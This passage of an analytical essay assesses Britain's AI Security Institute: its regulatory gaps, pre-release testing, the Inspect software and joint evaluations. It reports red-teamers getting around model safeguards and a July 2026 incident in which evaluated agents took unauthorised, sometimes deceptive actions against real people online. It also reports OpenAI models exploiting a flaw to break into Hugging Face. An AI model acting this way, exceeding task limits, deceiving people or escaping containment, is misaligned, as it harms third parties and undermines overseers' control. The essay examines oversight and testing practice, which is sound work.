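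Narayan had told Reuters in August that the government would consider regulation if it became a better way to protect the public, but warned against "obsessing only with the mechanism". *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praised the institute but warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the institute disagreed about a model's safety. It listed ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of any legal power to demand a model or stop its release.

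A British law would probably not have prevented the September dispute. The committee itself notes that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside Britain's legal reach. If a British statute required OpenAI to hand over a model and the White House told it not to, the company might launch later in Britain. The failures the Ada Lovelace Institute described in 2024 are a better argument for a law. In those cases no foreign government appears to have interfered, and the threat of losing a large market might have made the companies keep their promise.

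### Whether findings change models

Xander Davies told The New York Times that when his team at the British institute finds problems, companies try to fix them and report back. The team had recently got around the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing an official annual report, write that the institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

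These claims come from the institute and the department that housed it, and both had reasons to present the work as useful. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, also says that safeguards are improving, although the testers found a way around them in every system they tested. The institute may have helped improve them, but developers have their own large safety teams and might have made the same improvements without it.

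Developers' accounts are valuable, particularly when they describe a specific fault. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that American government testers had found two new security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and that it had fixed them within one business day. It also said it had changed its safeguards against biological misuse in response to reports from British testers. A company gains little by admitting that outsiders found faults its own engineers had missed, although it may want to look cooperative.

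Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview includes a section on external testing, so readers can look for outsiders' results alongside the company's own. But a developer decides what goes into its report and may leave out a government finding it disputes. Once a fault is no longer dangerous, an institute could publish an independent record of the date it told the developer, the date of the fix and the result of a second test. The second test matters most because a developer may block one method of attack and leave a similar one open.

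All of this is evidence that developers repair safeguards, but not that any of them has cancelled or delayed a release because of a government test. A repair may take a few days of engineers' time, while a company that delays a release could lose customers and investors. Developers' willingness to make repairs therefore doesn't show how they would respond if a test found a problem that no repair could fix.

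Ministers have used the institute's work more visibly. Burnham quoted from the letter by de Zoete and Burnikell when calling for an international agreement on AI. They wrote that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more powerful systems. They also believed that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, but said they remained "highly uncertain" about this, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham also told MPs about this uncertainty.

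The letter is harder to check than the Mythos evaluation, because another laboratory could in principle repeat a simulated attack but not a judgement about where the whole field is heading. People who believe the directors' forecasts in the letter do so partly because the institute's tests earned their trust. The institute was right to admit uncertainty, since it had twice found cyber capabilities growing faster than it had estimated. It may soon need the same trust for another purpose, because 10 Downing Street says it will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting.

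### Inspect

The British institute made Inspect, its evaluation software, free for anyone to use and change in May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* says the aim was to help a wide range of groups develop their own tests. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a procedure the model follows to attempt them, and a rule for scoring the answers. A scientist who doubts a result can run the same code and change one part at a time to see which one affects the result.

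The institute had just over 30 technical staff when it released Inspect and was only then publishing its first technical results, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. The release let other researchers examine how the institute worked before it had much of a record. This was a quick way to build a technical reputation, since programmers could find out within days whether the software was any good.

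According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, now use Inspect. They think it could become the industry standard, which would reduce costs for new testing firms and give the British institute a lasting influence on the field. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released more of the software behind its evaluations. Users who report faults in this code help the institute improve its own tests.

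A laboratory that uses Inspect gives stronger evidence of respect than one that only praises it, because switching to another tool later would take time. But this is evidence of respect for the institute's engineering, and the laboratory may still doubt that the institute would publish an unwelcome finding.

If every institute uses the same software, their results also become less independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two institutes each miss 20% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same dangerous model 4% of the time. If a fault in their shared software causes half of each institute's misses, that rises to about 11%. A foreign partner's agreement is then weaker evidence that a model is safe. Institutes could reduce this problem by sharing the software but writing some of their tasks and scoring rules separately.

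### When testers disagree

In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led the international network of institutes' first joint exercise, a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 model. They reported that small differences in method could affect the results, so honest testers can easily disagree.

The Mythos evaluation helps show how large such an effect can be. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack in 30% of its attempts. A laboratory that gives it one attempt has a 30% chance of recording a success, while a laboratory that gives it ten attempts and counts any success has a 97% chance. Both results are correct, but a minister who sees only the headlines may think one of the laboratories is incompetent.

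For this reason, the institutes have to agree on method before their agreement on results can mean much. The network, which now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice and open questions in measurement, according to the AI Security Institute. The new name puts measurement ahead of safety, which suggests that members see developing a common method as one of their main tasks.

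The British and American institutes also published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that its hacking abilities trailed those of leading American models. A joint report lets each team check the other's work, but if it gives only a single answer, readers can't see whether the teams disagreed at first. Readers could learn more if each team recorded its results before seeing the other's, and the report then gave both sets of figures and explained the differences.

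Joint work of this kind is one of the easier ways for a new institute to gain standing. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so an institute can test it without an agreement with its developer. A newcomer could run the same tests as the British, publish its figures and let scientists compare them. If the results matched, it would have some evidence of competence before any American developer had trusted it with a secret model. If they didn't, the newcomer might have made a mistake, or it might have found one in the British work, which would do even more for its reputation.

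The British institute also signed cooperation agreements with Australia and Germany in 2026. These give the newer institutes a respected partner, much like the well-known shareholders of young biotechnology firms. A shared test would be more informative than a joint statement because it would show what the newer institute's staff can do.

### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute discovered that AI agents in one of its own evaluations had taken unauthorised actions on the internet, starting on 25 July. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Some were deceptive, but the most serious attempts failed, and the institute's investigation found no harm outside the test.

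The evaluation compared seven models on two simulated networks. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These figures can't be used to compare the models reliably, because most of the actions were part of one sustained line of activity and the runs had influenced each other. The institute also said it could not be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

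The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the agents had not broken out of the institute's systems. This setup had been common practice in such evaluations, because a human attacker would also have the internet. The institute admitted that it had once judged the risk acceptable and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models became more capable.

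| What went wrong | What the institute is changing |
|---|---|
| Testers gave agents open access to the internet | Staff will have to justify internet access, and finer controls will limit it |
| General security monitoring noticed the activity only after it had happened | New monitoring will follow each run and be able to flag or block actions outside the task |
| Faulty instructions led some agents to treat the task as impossible to solve in the intended way | Staff will check that each task has correct instructions and a working solution |
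| Testers relied on the models' training to keep them within the limits of the task | Test designs will assume that a capable model may exceed those limits |

These were ordinary mistakes in planning and supervision, and the institute had recent warning of the danger. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The unauthorised actions in the British test began four days later. OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, whereas the institute had allowed internet access in its test. Even so, OpenAI's disclosure was a good reason to stop and check any test that gave similar agents an open connection.

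The institute's precautions did not prevent the incident, but it responded quickly. Once its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, they stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. By 5 August the institute had published its account, which Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, introduced with "It happened again." The institute also contacted the people and organisations affected, and worked with the software platform where much of the activity took place to remove what the agents had left behind.

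The disclosure is evidence of candour, but the institute was not entirely free to stay silent, because people outside it had already seen some of the agents' activity and others needed a warning. Suppose a candid institute would disclose such an incident 95% of the time, and a timid one 60% of the time because it feared a leak. Someone who had thought the institute equally likely to be either would then raise their estimate that it was candid from 50% to 61%. In the earlier illustration, a damaging finding about a developer's model raised the same estimate to 75%.

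The report's details are better evidence than the decision to publish it. Nobody outside the institute could have known that some of the instructions were faulty, or that its monitoring was not designed for the job. The institute could have blamed the models and left these facts out. Including them made it easier for critics to argue that it had been careless, and gave other laboratories a chance to avoid the same errors.

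Parts of its account are more flattering. The institute wrote that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", although the testers were trying to measure something else and found the behaviour through a general security alert. It also described itself as a capable organisation with strong safety practices. Its staff may be capable, but in several cases only alert outsiders prevented a worse result.

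The incident should affect trust in the institute's ability to run tests safely more than trust in its results. The figures from the Mythos evaluation in April are no less accurate because a different test went wrong in July. But the institute is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. If it finds any, it will have to explain why its earlier checks missed it, and readers may wonder what else those checks missed.

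Developers seem to have been forgiving. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release about a month later. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 at almost the same time, but the American restrictions are enough to explain its decision, since no organisation outside the United States got the model. The decision need not have been a response to the trouble in July, most of which Anthropic's earlier model had caused. Both companies had also recently disclosed incidents in their own tests, so they were in a poor position to criticise the British one.

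The institute also planned an independent review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, but was still discussing the review's scope when it published the report. If METR can read the complete records of all 122 runs and publish its conclusions without the institute's approval, it can check the institute's account of itself much as the engineers in Gujarat checked the auditors' readings. A review limited to records the institute selected would be a much weaker check.
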